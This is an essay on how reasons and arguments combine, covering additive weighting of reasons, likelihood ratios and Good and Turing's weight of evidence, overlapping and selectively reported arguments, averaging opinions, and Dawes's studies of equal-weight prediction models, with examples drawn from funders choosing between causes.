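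Multiplication is a simple example. Suppose that the good a grant does equals the number of people at risk times the share of the risk that the grant removes. Doubling the number of people doubles the benefit if the grant removes 1% of the risk, but adds nothing if it removes none. A funder who adds scores for size and for what money can do would rank a cause with scores of 10 and 0 above one with scores of 4 and 4, by 10 to 8, even though money achieves nothing for the first cause.

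Kagan's objection is decisive against adding those two scores. But the funder can still multiply size by effect for each group of people a grant would help, and then add the results for separate groups.

Tucker accepts that the weight of a reason depends on its context but denies that this stops weights from adding. Three children weigh less in space than at home, but in both places their combined weight is the sum of their separate weights. Similarly, a promise normally has weight but may have none if someone extracted it by force. Tucker argues that one should first settle how much each reason weighs in the circumstances and then add the weights.

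Tucker's test case concerns two people, Bert and Ernie. A benefit to either has a weight of 10 when only he can receive it, but when both can benefit, the total weight is 18. Tucker interprets this total as 9 + 9 rather than as a failure of addition, because each benefit slightly reduces the other's weight.

Dalia Drai objects that adjusting weights in this way can rescue addition from any counterexample, because one can find weights to produce any given total. Tucker answers that the adjustments have to be systematic. If one benefit weakens another in this case, it must do so across a wide range of similar cases, and an adjustment invented for a single example will have implausible results in others.

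This is a fair defence of addition as an explanation, but it is less useful for making predictions. Tucker gets the adjusted weights of 9 and 9 by starting from the total of 18, which a funder does not yet know. Knowing that adjusted weights add does not help the funder until someone has adjusted them. Tucker leaves the related task of saying which reasons are basic, and where their weights overlap, to substantive ethical theories.

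### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling argues that the additive model fails even in cases less odd than the jogger's. In his version of the model, each feature adds its weight to the total if present and subtracts it if absent, and one ought to act when the total is above zero.

Suppose you want a plant that needs little watering and flowers in summer, and you should buy one only if it does both. If each feature has a weight of 1, a plant with only one of them scores 1 − 1 = 0. This is not above zero, so the model correctly rules out buying it. Now suppose you still need baked beans and a purple scarf, and you should enter a shop if it sells either. A shop that sells only beans also scores 0, so the model wrongly rules out entering it. If a score of exactly zero were enough, the model would be right about the shop but wrong about the plant.

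Unequal weights do not help. For the shop, the weight of beans and the weight of the scarf would each have to be greater than the other. Adding those two inequalities gives 0 > 0, the same contradiction that a cycle of comparisons produces.

Keeling considers four repairs and rejects them all:

- **Changing the threshold from case to case.** Something other than the reasons must then set it. It cannot be the fact that both features are needed, because that is a fact about the verdicts, which the threshold is supposed to explain.
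- **Using ranges instead of exact weights.** If every value in the ranges must favour the act, the model handles the plant and not the shop. If one favourable combination is enough, it handles the shop and not the plant.
- **Giving an absent feature no weight instead of negative weight.** This works for the shop, but a plant with one good feature now scores above zero.
- **Adding a constant to the total.** A negative constant works for the plant and a positive one for the shop, but Keeling finds nothing in ordinary deliberation that the constant could stand for.

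His objection to the constant is much weaker when money is involved, because the plant has a price. If the price counts for 15 against buying the plant and each feature counts for 10 in favour, one feature is not enough to justify buying it, but two are. Entering the shop takes a minute or so, which might count for 2 against going in, so either item is enough to justify it. Addition gives the right verdict on the plant, the shop and the toll bridge if the weight against acting varies from case to case and absent features have no weight.

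Keeling limits his proof to cases in which all the background considerations balance. A funder is rarely in that position, because funding one cause leaves less money for others. The dilemma has more force in one of his moral examples, a witness who should affirm a statement only if doing so is both honest and just, because nothing in that example corresponds to the loss to other causes. So Keeling may have shown that addition is not a complete theory of reasons, but his argument does little to undermine its use in budgeting.

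### Starting from the whole

The philosopher Campbell Brown (2013) holds in *The Composition of Reasons* that several reasons combine into a larger reason of which they are parts, and that what someone ought to do depends on the largest reasons, each of which includes everything relevant about an option. Brown starts with these largest reasons and considers the weights of their parts afterwards, which reverses the usual order.

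Brown's argument against building up from the parts uses four drinks: black coffee, coffee with milk, neat whisky and whisky with milk. If each ingredient had a fixed weight and the weights always summed, milk would improve coffee if and only if it improved whisky. But many people take milk in their coffee and would hate it in their whisky, without being irrational.

He also distinguishes two meanings of the weight of a part. You can weigh a bicycle's handlebar by taking it off and putting it on the scales, or by weighing the bicycle with and without it and subtracting. Both methods give the same answer for a handlebar, but they may give different answers for reasons. The benefit to Bert weighs 10 in isolation, but it adds only 8 (18 − 10) to a case that already includes the benefit to Ernie. Tucker's 9 is a third figure, which he chose so that the parts would sum to the whole.

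For Brown, the mistake is to measure a reason's isolated weight and use it as its added weight, or the reverse. He doesn't think either is the true weight. He proves that the weights sum if the two agree for every reason in every combination, so we can find out when addition is safe by checking whether they agree.

Brown's positive argument is that two people who give every whole option the same weight will agree about what to do, however differently they divide the options into reasons. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how anyone arrives at the weight of a whole option. Nair objects to theories that treat the combined strength of reasons as a brute fact, because it is hard to believe that the case for paying the toll has nothing to do with the film and the dinner. Brown need not believe that, because he thinks weighing a whole means weighing its parts together. But his view does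 not predict whether a given pair of reasons will have a combined weight of 35 or 20.

A funder can apply his approach by estimating what would happen with a grant and without it. If the funder can do that well, a list of reasons is useful mainly for checking that the estimate has left nothing out.

### Where the numbers come from

All the strengths used so far are invented. Nair's first challenge to anyone who speaks of adding reasons is to find a suitable way to represent their strength and give some basis for it. The second is to explain how strengths combine, so that the theory adds them in the original bridge case but not in the cases where adding fails.

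He looks for answers in the theory of evidence, where the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a common measure of support, adds across pieces of evidence that are independent in a particular sense. His example of support that doesn't add involves John and Bill, who avoid each other. Learning that John will be at a party is a reason to believe that exactly one of them will be there, and so is learning that Bill will. Learning both refutes that claim. The two pieces of evidence aren't independent in the required sense, so the theory does not predict a sum.

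Nair then asks whether this apparatus also applies to reasons for acting. The answer depends on whether a theory reduces reasons to something else. Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star reduce a reason for an act to evidence that one ought to do it. If they are right, a reason is as strong as that evidence. The numbers come from a rational person's degrees of confidence, for which there are independent arguments, and reasons add whenever the evidence does. A theory could also replace "one ought to do it" with "it is good" or "it satisfies a desire". Nair concludes that theories with this structure can meet both challenges.

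A critical blog post, *Nair on adding up reasons*, gives a counterexample to the version that uses "ought". Suppose everyone knows that option A is best, B second best and C worst. There can still be good reasons for B, but they are not evidence that one ought to choose B, because it is already clear that one ought to choose A. Similarly, if a funder knew that work on pandemics was the best use of its money, there could still be good reasons to work on reducing AI risk, but they would not be evidence that AI risk should come first.

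The post's author prefers to say that a reason for an act is something that raises the act's expected value, and doubts that there is one privileged measure of how much. Funders who already estimate expected benefits have a unit for measuring reasons, so Nair's first challenge is easier for them than for ethics in general. But there is no obvious way to measure reasons that aren't benefits, such as a promise to a grantee, in that unit.

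Other philosophers think that reasons are basic and do not reduce to anything else. Nair proves that one can derive probabilities from the strengths of reasons to believe, if those strengths obey certain axioms. The same method does not work for reasons for acting. When one claim is evidence for another, the second is also evidence for the first, but reasons for acting are not symmetrical in this way. For example, a promise to help Callie move house is a reason to help her, but helping her is not a reason to have promised.

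Sher's result fits action better. He starts with the weights of reasons and derives both probabilities and values from them. But Sher and Nair both assume that strengths are numbers. Nair therefore concludes that non-reductive theories can meet the second challenge but have not yet met the first, though he is optimistic that they will.

### A test for overlap

Brown's two ways of weighing a handlebar suggest a test that a funder can apply without settling any of these disputes. Given two reasons to prioritise a cause, the funder can ask whether one has its full force both with and without the other. If it does, the two should be added. If it has less force when the other is present, the two overlap, and only the force that remains should go into the sum. If it has more, each depends on the other, and they should not be added.

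| Already counted | New reason | Force of the new reason |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar goes further | Few people work on it | None |
| It protects people now alive | It protects future people | Full |
| It prevents human extinction | It protects people now alive | Only for disasters short of extinction |
| The grant could pay for research | The same grant could pay for policy work instead | Only as a fallback |
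| The problem is large | Money can reduce it | More than it has alone |

It is easy to count the same advantage twice in the top row. When few people work on a problem, the best projects may still lack money, so the next dollar goes further. If "it is cheap" means that a given benefit costs little, it describes the same advantage again. If few people work on the problem because nobody has found anything useful to do, their small number is no reason to fund it. The number of people working on a problem is useful evidence of what the next dollar would achieve, but it isn't a further benefit, and it adds nothing if the funder already has a reliable estimate.

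Counting this advantage three times can change the decision. Suppose a funder gives AI risk 8 out of 10 for each of the three descriptions and 3 for the quality of the evidence that spending works. Pandemics get 5 for each of the three and 9 for evidence. AI risk wins by 27 to 24. If the funder counts the three descriptions once, pandemics win by 14 to 11. (The scores are invented, and a funder might have good grounds for weighting marginal value more heavily than evidence. But that should be a deliberate choice and not a by-product of how many phrases someone found for it.)

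When "cheap" instead means that the total cost is low, it describes a separate advantage, at least for a funder who could pay for all of a small programme but only a useless fraction of a large one. The test has to apply to what a phrase means in context.

Protecting people alive now and protecting future people are separate benefits because they go to different people. Saving the present generation would matter just as much if no others followed, and counting future people does not make it matter less. A funder who thinks each additional beneficiary counts for slightly less would make a correction like Tucker's for Bert and Ernie. "It prevents human extinction" overlaps with both benefits, since extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent future people from existing. A list that contains all three claims counts both groups twice, except for any people the work would save from lesser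 disasters.

Testing reasons in pairs can miss a conflict that appears only when three or more are combined. Suppose an exhibition worth 10 opens across the bridge, and a visitor has time for any two of the film, dinner and the exhibition, but not all three. Every pair passes the test, yet the best available evening is worth 35, not 45. A research group that could carry out any two of three promising projects, but not all three, is in the same position. Each new reason therefore needs to be tested against all the reasons already in the total, taken together.

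## When separate arguments for the same claim add up

The strength of evidence has an agreed unit, unlike the strength of a reason for acting. The statistician I. J. Good illustrates this in *Weight of Evidence* with a die that is either fair or loaded. The probability of a six is 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair. A six is therefore twice as probable with a loaded die, so its *likelihood ratio* is 2. Any other result is evidence that the die is fair, because the probability of not rolling a six is 2/3 with a loaded die and 5/6 with a fair one, a ratio of 4/5.

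Suppose a box holds 90 loaded dice and 360 fair ones, and someone rolls each of them once. About 30 of the loaded dice and 60 of the fair ones will show a six. The *odds* of loaded to fair are 1 to 4 in the whole box, but 1 to 2 among the dice that showed a six. If someone rolls the dice that showed a six again, about 10 of each kind will show a second six, which doubles the odds again, to 1 to 1.

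### The odds rule

The same calculation works for any claim. The probability that a claim is true and the evidence turns up is the prior probability of the claim times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. The probability that the claim is false and the evidence turns up is a product of the same form. Dividing one product by the other gives

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

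With several pieces of evidence, we can multiply by each likelihood ratio in turn, provided the pieces are *conditionally independent*. This means that if we already knew whether the claim was true, we would learn nothing about one piece from another. Rolls of a single die from the box meet this condition, although they are not independent in the ordinary sense. The chance of a six on the first roll is 20%. After one six, the chance of another is 22%, because the die is now more likely to be loaded. But if we already knew whether the die was loaded, the first roll would not change the chance of a six on the second.

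Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and there are five independent arguments for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each argument doubles the odds, so together they raise them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Any one argument alone would have raised the probability only to 33%.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Good calls the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the *weight of evidence*, which is added to the initial log-odds to give the final log-odds. He learned the method, essentially an application of Bayes's theorem, from Alan Turing, who used it to break German codes in 1941. Turing's unit was the *ban*. A tenth of a ban, or *deciban*, corresponds to a ratio of about 5/4, and Good thought it was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, so the five arguments in the example add 15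 decibans and move the claim from −6 to +9.

Increases in probability do not add in this way. The first argument raises the probability from 20% to 33%, and ten increases of that size would take it to 153%. Good makes the same objection to measuring support by the rise in probability. A rise of 25 points is possible from 50% or 75%, but not from 90%.

We still have to estimate the numbers. In a criminal trial, the exact evidence presented would be very improbable whether or not the accused is guilty, and Good thought that people could judge the ratio of the two probabilities more easily than either one. The prior odds can be harder to judge, because they are far lower if we regard the accused as a random inhabitant of the world than if we know that he lives in the village where the crime took place. Good suggested splitting the evidence into pieces, judging the odds both piece by piece and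 all at once, and checking that the answers agree. Imagining that the evidence arrived in a different order can also help, because the order should not affect the final odds.

### When the arguments overlap

If all five arguments repeat one point in different words, the last four add nothing to the first. The odds double only once, to 1 to 2, so the probability is 33% instead of 89%.

Nair gives a short proof of an exact rule that covers every case between these two. The combined weight of two pieces of evidence is the weight of the first plus the weight the second has once we know the first. If the second merely repeats the first, it adds no weight. The rule always holds, but using it requires judging each argument in light of all the earlier ones.

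A simpler formula gives a sense of how much overlap matters. Treat each argument as a reading from an instrument, and suppose that the readings are equally informative, that their errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that the errors of any two readings have the same correlation, ρ. If the errors are independent, averaging *n* readings divides the variance of the error by *n*. If they are correlated, it divides the variance only by

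n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula gives the number of independent readings that *n* correlated readings are equivalent to. For five arguments with a correlation of 0.5, that number is 5/3, or about 1.7. Multiplying the odds by 2 to the power 1.7, or about 3.2, gives a probability of 44%.

| Correlation | Five arguments count as | Final probability | The most that any number could count as |
|---|---|---|---|
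| 0 | 5 | 89% | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 75% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 44% | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 1 |

The last column matters most to anyone planning to collect more arguments. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand arguments provide less support than two independent ones, and the probability never reaches 50%. One argument from an unrelated source would raise the probability more than another thousand of the same kind.

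Nobody knows the correlation between two arguments as precisely as they might for two instrument readings. Often the overlap comes from one shared assumption that could be false, and it is then better to model that assumption directly. Suppose a laboratory reports that fibres, blood and a footprint from a crime scene all match the accused. Each match is certain if he is guilty. If he is innocent, each has a 10% chance of occurring by accident, but there is also a 5% chance that the staff report a match whatever they find. One match then has a likelihood ratio of about 7. Multiplying three such ratios gives 328, but the correct figure for all three matches is about 20, and no number of further matches from the same laboratory could raise it above 20. After three matches, nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the laboratory is dishonest, even though that possibility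 hardly affects the weight of a single match.

Dependence can also make evidence stronger. According to Good, conditional independence usually requires both the claim and its denial to be "simple", meaning that each fixes the probability of every possible result. Many claims are not simple. "AI risk is above 1%" is true if the risk is 2% and also if it is 60%, and we would expect different evidence in those two cases. "The die is loaded" is not simple either if half of the loaded dice show a six on a quarter of rolls and the other half on five rolls in twelve. The average is still one in three, so one six still has a ratio of 2. But two sixes have a ratio of 4.25 instead of 4, because the first six makes it more likely that the die, if loaded, is one of the heavily loaded ones.

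Even when the evidence is independent, a true claim can also have little evidence in its favour just through bad luck. Turing found that if the weight of evidence for a true hypothesis follows a normal distribution, its spread is surprisingly large. In Good's example, an experimenter expects 16 decibans in favour of the truth, a ratio of 40, but has a one-in-six chance of getting a ratio below about 2.5 and the same chance of getting one above about 600.

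### Chains, cables and leaky buckets

The odds rule applies to arguments that each support the same claim. Many arguments are instead steps towards a claim, and all of the steps have to hold. If there are five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga called this the problem of "dwindling probabilities" and raised it against historical arguments for Christian doctrine, which first have to make it probable that God exists. Richard Swinburne, whose own argument was one of the targets, replied in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*.

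A chain gives only a minimum for the probability of its conclusion, because the conclusion might be true for some other reason. The 33% assumes that each step is 80% likely given that the earlier ones are true. If each step is 80% likely on its own, but the steps are either all true or all false, the whole chain is 80% likely. Correlation between steps therefore strengthens a chain, although correlation between separate arguments usually weakens their combined support.

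In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce said that philosophical reasoning should be like a cable, whose fibres can be very slender if there are enough of them and they are closely connected, rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. Pieces of evidence combined in this way should all support the same claim but should not depend on one another.

Law (2017), in *A cumulative case for existence of God*, gives the example of a murder trial, where the evidence works like a cable of this sort. Jones, who is accused of murdering Smith, had a motive and an opportunity but no alibi, fibres from his clothes were at the scene, an eyewitness saw him commit the murder, and he confessed to a cellmate. If the defence discredits one of these items, the rest may still be enough to convict him, whereas an argument that works like a chain fails if it loses one link. In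 the five-argument example, losing one argument reduces the odds from 8 to 1 to 4 to 1, and the probability from 89% to 80%.

A prosecutor can also arrange evidence of this kind as a chain. Wehr (2015), in *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues*, imagines a prosecution that asks the defence to accept the premise that if the murder weapon belonged to the suspect, the eyewitness saw the suspect fleeing and the blood near the victim was the suspect's, then the suspect is guilty. The defence then needs to refute only the weakest of the three claims. But accepting the premise is a concession, because all three claims could be true of an innocent person. For example, an associate might have taken the suspect's gun and injured the suspect, who was trying to defend the victim.

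Wehr distrusts loose lists of reasons because they place too great a burden on critics. A critic who refutes one item has only weakened the case, and its author can still rely on the others. Wehr thinks the author should spell out how much each reason contributes when the problem is serious and there is time. One way is to state a likelihood ratio for each argument. If a critic then persuades the author that one of the ratios should be 1 instead of 2, both can see that the odds have halved.

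The best-known objection to cumulative cases is the philosopher Antony Flew's remark that if one leaky bucket does not hold water, ten leaky buckets will not hold it either. Religious writers have since used it against atheists. Michael Poole, in *The New Atheism*, accuses atheists of presenting individually defective arguments as if they should be persuasive together. The usual reply is that ten leaky buckets placed inside one another can hold water if their holes do not line up. Similarly, an objection that defeats one argument may not affect another.

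Flew is right about arguments that give no support at all. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and ten of them together still have a ratio of 1. An argument that gives some support, but not enough, has a ratio above 1, and several such arguments can be enough together. The blog post *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism* (exapologist, 2007) explains Swinburne's terms for this difference between some support and enough. A good *C-inductive* argument raises the probability of a claim, and a good *P-inductive* argument makes the claim more probable than not. Each of the five arguments in the example is C-inductive, but none alone is P-inductive from a starting point of 20%. It takes three of them to pass 50%. A funder doesn't need to reach 50%, because a much smaller chance of a catastrophe can be worth paying to reduce.

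Strict deductive arguments can also add up for someone who doesn't know which premises are true, as Pruss (2015) shows in *Counting up arguments*. This is less obvious, because a single sound argument proves the conclusion and makes the others superfluous, while unsound arguments seem to contribute nothing. Suppose a premise and a conclusion at first seem unrelated, and each has a probability of one half. The four combinations of true and false are then equally likely. Discovering a valid argument from the premise to the conclusion rules out the combination in which the premise is true and the conclusion false. The conclusion is true in two of the remaining three combinations, so its odds double from 1:1 to 2:1.

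Each further argument from an unrelated 50–50 premise doubles the odds again, and each argument against the conclusion halves them. Three arguments for and one against give the conclusion a probability of 80%, and ten for and two against give it 99.6%. Pruss presents this as a toy model and says that a realistic one would need different probabilities for different premises. If the premises remain independent, an argument whose premise has a probability of *s* multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *s*). Weak arguments therefore add up, but many of them can still raise the odds less than one strong argument does. Ten arguments with 10% premises together multiply the odds by about 2.9, whereas one argument with a 90% premise multiplies them by 10.

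In the model, discovering a valid argument for a conclusion also lowers the probability of the argument's premise from one half to one third, because the premise is true in only one of the three remaining combinations. Someone who already thought the conclusion very unlikely would respond to a valid argument for it mostly by doubting the premise.

### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Sinick, a mathematician by training, used to look for a single relatively strong argument on each important question, such as whether philanthropists should focus on reducing AI risk. Sinick's answer to that question changed often and substantially as new evidence came in. Some other people seemed to form more reliable views on such questions. Sinick eventually concluded that they relied on many independent weak arguments and took whichever position those arguments collectively supported.

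Sinick's main example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university increases people's expected earnings. There are six arguments for it:

- Graduates in quantitative subjects earn more.
- Finance and software, two of the best-paid fields, require quantitative skills.
- A quantitative degree signals intelligence to employers.
- Quantitative work gives students more objective feedback on their thinking.
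- Conventional wisdom supports the claim.
- Sinick knows many clever people who enjoy attacking conventional wisdom, and none of them has attacked this piece of it.

Each argument has an obvious weakness. The graduates may have been more capable or better connected to start with, school mathematics may be enough for the jobs, and conventional wisdom is often wrong. But these objections have little in common. If each had a 50% chance of defeating its argument, and they were independent, all six would succeed only about 1.5% of the time. Sinick acknowledged some overlap between the objections and settled on about 90% confidence.

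The 1.5% is the chance that all six arguments fail, not the chance that the claim is false. The claim could be true even if every argument failed, and an argument can survive its objections without proving anything. The odds rule is a better check. Starting from even odds, six independent arguments need a likelihood ratio of only 1.44 each to raise the claim's probability to 90%.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. One commenter pointed out that the figures on graduates' earnings and well-paid jobs are largely the same evidence. Sinick also thought the conventional wisdom probably came from the same correlation between degrees and earnings. If the six arguments had a correlation of 0.5, they would raise the probability to 65% instead of 90%.

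Sinick later described a case in which seemingly separate reasons could all fail together because they share a hidden cause. An investor likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, impressive people are joining it and the company itself looks good. All four could be effects of a bubble. The bubble may be driving the sector's growth, the colleagues may not have noticed it, the impressive recruits may be following everyone else, and the general enthusiasm may have influenced the investor's own judgement.

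Even so, a list has practical advantages over a single argument. Sinick found that combining the six considerations into one argument made them harder to tell apart and left out those that did not fit. New counter-evidence also meant rethinking the whole argument instead of changing one item on a list. Sinick also thought that, outside mathematics and the hard sciences, relatively strong arguments are often much weaker than they look.

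Some commenters thought the long tail of weak arguments would rarely matter, because the strongest few provide most of the evidence. The logarithms partly support this view, since one argument with a ratio of 32 weighs as much as five with a ratio of 2, or about 36 with a ratio of 1.1. A ratio of 1.1 is less than half a deciban, a smaller difference than Good thought people could perceive, so someone with dozens of such arguments may not even know which side each one favours. Sinick made the more modest claim that people can keep track of about four to eight weak arguments, which is often enough to do better than relying on one relatively strong argument.

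Another dispute concerned the physicist Roger Penrose's theory of consciousness. Sinick considered it very unlikely but gave it slightly more credence because great physicists are often right. A commenter objected that Penrose is wrong, so the method had moved Sinick away from the truth. Sinick compared the adjustment to wearing a seat belt, which is sensible even on journeys without a crash. Sinick has the stronger argument, because good reasoning sometimes raises the probability of a false claim. If a loaded die would land on six one time in three, a six from a fair die doubles the odds that it is loaded, and anyone who doesn't know the die is fair should accept that increase. Rolling a fair die multiplies those odds by 2 one time in six and by 4/5 five times in six, for an average factor of exactly 1. Turing proved that the average factor in favour of a false hypothesis is always 1, provided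 that one counts every result.

### Arguments that someone has selected

People do not usually hear every result. One of Sinick's critics observed that wanting a conclusion to be true does not make it easy to produce a rigorous argument for it, but does make it easy to think of weak ones and to overlook weak arguments for the other side. The critic added that a person's social circle also affects which arguments they hear. Someone surrounded by supporters of the Blue party will hear dozens of weak arguments for Blue policies and few for Green ones, even on questions where the Greens are right.

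Sinick replied to the charge of bias that the method requires listing the arguments on both sides and comparing them. Sinick added that when the stakes are high, one should ask people who hold the opposite view for their arguments. Sinick accepted that the method has a serious weakness when someone's company is all on one side, and recommended combining it with a search for a strong argument.

Selective reporting can make evidence worthless. Suppose someone wants to convince you that a die is loaded, rolls it in private until it has shown five sixes, and reports only the sixes. Five sixes have a combined likelihood ratio of 32. But anyone who keeps rolling will get five sixes from any die, so you would get the same report whether the die is loaded or fair, and the report's likelihood ratio is 1. You need to know the number of rolls. If there were 15, the ten other results reduce the ratio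 from 32 to about 3.4. If there were 30, the 25 other results reduce it to about 0.12, which is strong evidence that the die is fair.

For arguments, the number of rolls corresponds to how hard people searched and how many ideas they discarded. A listener seldom knows this but can estimate how many arguments of this quality they would expect to hear if the claim were false. Suppose a well-funded campaign has produced five plausible arguments. You judge that it had a 60% chance of producing at least five if its claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which changes prior odds of 1 to 4 into 0.3 to 1, or a probability of 23%. Someone who gave each argument a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplied them would have reached 89%.

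If you would have expected a campaign of that size to produce ten good arguments even if its claim were false, and more if it were true, then hearing only five should lower your confidence. Five arguments for the claim would count for much more if they came from people who were trying to refute it than if they came from its supporters.

This correction applies to what a listener infers from the fact that somebody produced the arguments. A listener who checks an argument directly, for example by repeating a measurement it relies on, gains new evidence that does not depend on who produced the argument.

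Sinick's critic suggested that people who hear mostly from one side should ignore the number of arguments and compare the best one on each side. This removes much of the bias but not all of it, because the best of forty Blue arguments is likely to be better than the best of three Green ones even if the two sides are equally good. The critic also suggested working out the strongest possible version of the Green argument, which removes some of the remaining bias.

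Another commenter doubted that the number of arguments people find for a position depends more on whether it is true than on whether they already believe it. Sinick replied that, before looking at the evidence, people could ask what the world would be like if the claim were true and write down four to eight independent predictions to check. Failed predictions count against the claim, so this is like agreeing on the number of rolls in advance. The procedure works best when the predictions would probably fail if the claim were false. People who already know most of the relevant facts can still choose predictions they expect to succeed.

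### Adding and averaging opinions

Opinions are also evidence, but averaging them can understate that evidence when people have separate information. Suppose five people start from the same prior probability of 20%. Each hears a different one of the five independent arguments and then reports a probability of 33%. The average is 33%, but someone who had heard all five arguments would report 89%. The correct probability can be more extreme than any of the opinions because the evidence behind them adds up.

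If all five people have heard the same argument, the right answer is about 33%, because the other four reports add no new evidence. Averaging is still useful because people with the same information may judge it differently. If they report 20%, 30%, 35%, 35% and 45%, taking the average of 33% removes some of their individual errors.

To add opinions, we also need to know where people started. In log-odds, the combined view is the shared prior plus each person's shift from it. The five who moved from 20% to 33% each had evidence for the claim. If they had started at 50%, each would have had evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and the combined odds would be 1 to 32, or 3%. The same five reports of 33% can therefore justify a final probability of 89%, 33% or 3%.

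Most advisers share some of their information but not all of it. Suppose two of them start at 20%, and both read a public report that doubles the odds. Each also has separate private evidence that doubles the odds again, so both say 50%. Averaging their answers gives 50%, which ignores that each has evidence the other lacks. Applying both advisers' full updates to the starting odds gives 80%, which counts the public report twice. Counting the report once and each piece of private evidence once gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

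After people share their evidence, their opinions are no longer independent. If the five people who each heard one argument meet and explain their arguments to one another, each should leave 89% confident in the claim. Anyone who then consults them should also be 89% confident. Treating the five new opinions as independent and adding them would wrongly give odds of more than eight million to one.

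## Experiments on counting, weighing and averaging reasons

The odds rule requires a likelihood ratio for every argument and a judgement about how far the arguments overlap. People comparing causes rarely have either, so they may be tempted to list the considerations on each side and count them. Psychologists have tested that shortcut since the 1970s, mostly on predictions such as which students will get good grades. They have also studied how lists of arguments affect readers, which is a separate question because accuracy and persuasiveness can each occur without the other.

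### Whether simple counting decides well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes collected studies in which people predicted an outcome from several scores. In one, a university's admissions committee rated applicants, and some years later the faculty rated the students who had enrolled. Dawes checked how well the committee's ratings predicted the faculty's, and how well a formula would have predicted them from three facts in each file: an examination score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college.

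The usual formula is a weighted sum of the scores, with the weights that best fit data on past students. Dawes also tried formulas that ignore those data. In one, every score has the same weight. In another, the weights are random except for their sign, which is set so that better grades always count in an applicant's favour.

Scores need a common scale before anyone can add them. Dawes imagines one applicant with 750 in the examination and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of how much applicants typically differ, is 70 points for the examination and 0.25 for grades. The first applicant is 1 standard deviation ahead on the examination and 1.6 behind on grades, so equal weights favour the second.

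The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The last column covers only cases that were not used to set the weights.

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
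| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the human judges in every row and better than the fitted weights in three of the four rows, although two of those three concern the same students. Some of the comparisons with humans were weak, because the people predicting grades were themselves graduate students and the admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 cases. But 29 clinical psychologists judged the psychiatric patients, and only five of them did better than equal weights.

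Dawes's explanation is that people are good at picking out which factors matter but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the recorded features did.

Equal weights do well against fitted ones when data are scarce, because fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 past cases per score to do better on new cases. Equal weights did better for the 90 students, who had ten scores each, or nine cases per score, while fitted weights did much better for the psychiatric patients, who had eleven scores each, or 78 cases per score.

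Using the wrong weights also makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose the right formula for two unrelated scores is X + 2Y, and someone uses 2X + Y instead. The two totals still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y themselves have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that using equal weights loses almost no accuracy under very general conditions. When one option is ahead in every respect (dominance), any positive weights favour it. Şimşek found that this happens often.

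But the choice of weights matters a great deal when high scores in one respect go with low scores in another. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the right and wrong totals have a correlation of only 0.5, and at −0.8 they have none. Causes on a funder's shortlist may well follow this pattern. A cause with a modest worst case and poor evidence that money helps would probably not have reached the shortlist, so the shortlisted causes with the worst possible outcomes will tend to have the thinnest evidence.

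The example from Dawes that is closest to a funding decision concerns police bullets. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a handgun bullet that would be better at stopping people from shooting back, but opponents said the proposed bullet would cause far worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and the policymakers settled on three aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the aims equally and found a bullet that all the parties accepted.

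The equal weights were only partly responsible for the success. The new bullet was better than the old one in all three respects, so it would have ranked higher under any weights. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were also almost interchangeable, since both depend on how far a bullet penetrates. Weighting the three aims equally therefore gave about two thirds of the total weight to that one property. Hammond and Adelman probably helped most by separating the question of what a bullet should do, which was for policymakers, from the question of what each bullet does, which was for ballistics experts.

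### Later tests and their limits

Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples* (2015), compared simple rules with statistical methods on 63 data sets, on subjects from ecology to sport. Each method had to say which of two objects ranked higher on some outcome. One of the rules, *tallying*, counts the attributes that favour each object and picks the one with more. When the methods could learn from only a few past comparisons, tallying was generally the most accurate. When they could learn from half the objects in each data set, it came last:

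| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (fitted weights) | 74.7% |
| Decision trees | 74.6% |
| The most reliable attribute that differs | 74.3% |
| One attribute only | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

A single well-chosen attribute did slightly better than a count of all of them. Dawes mentions a similar case, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were correct about 74% of the time, whereas predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were correct about 80% of the time.

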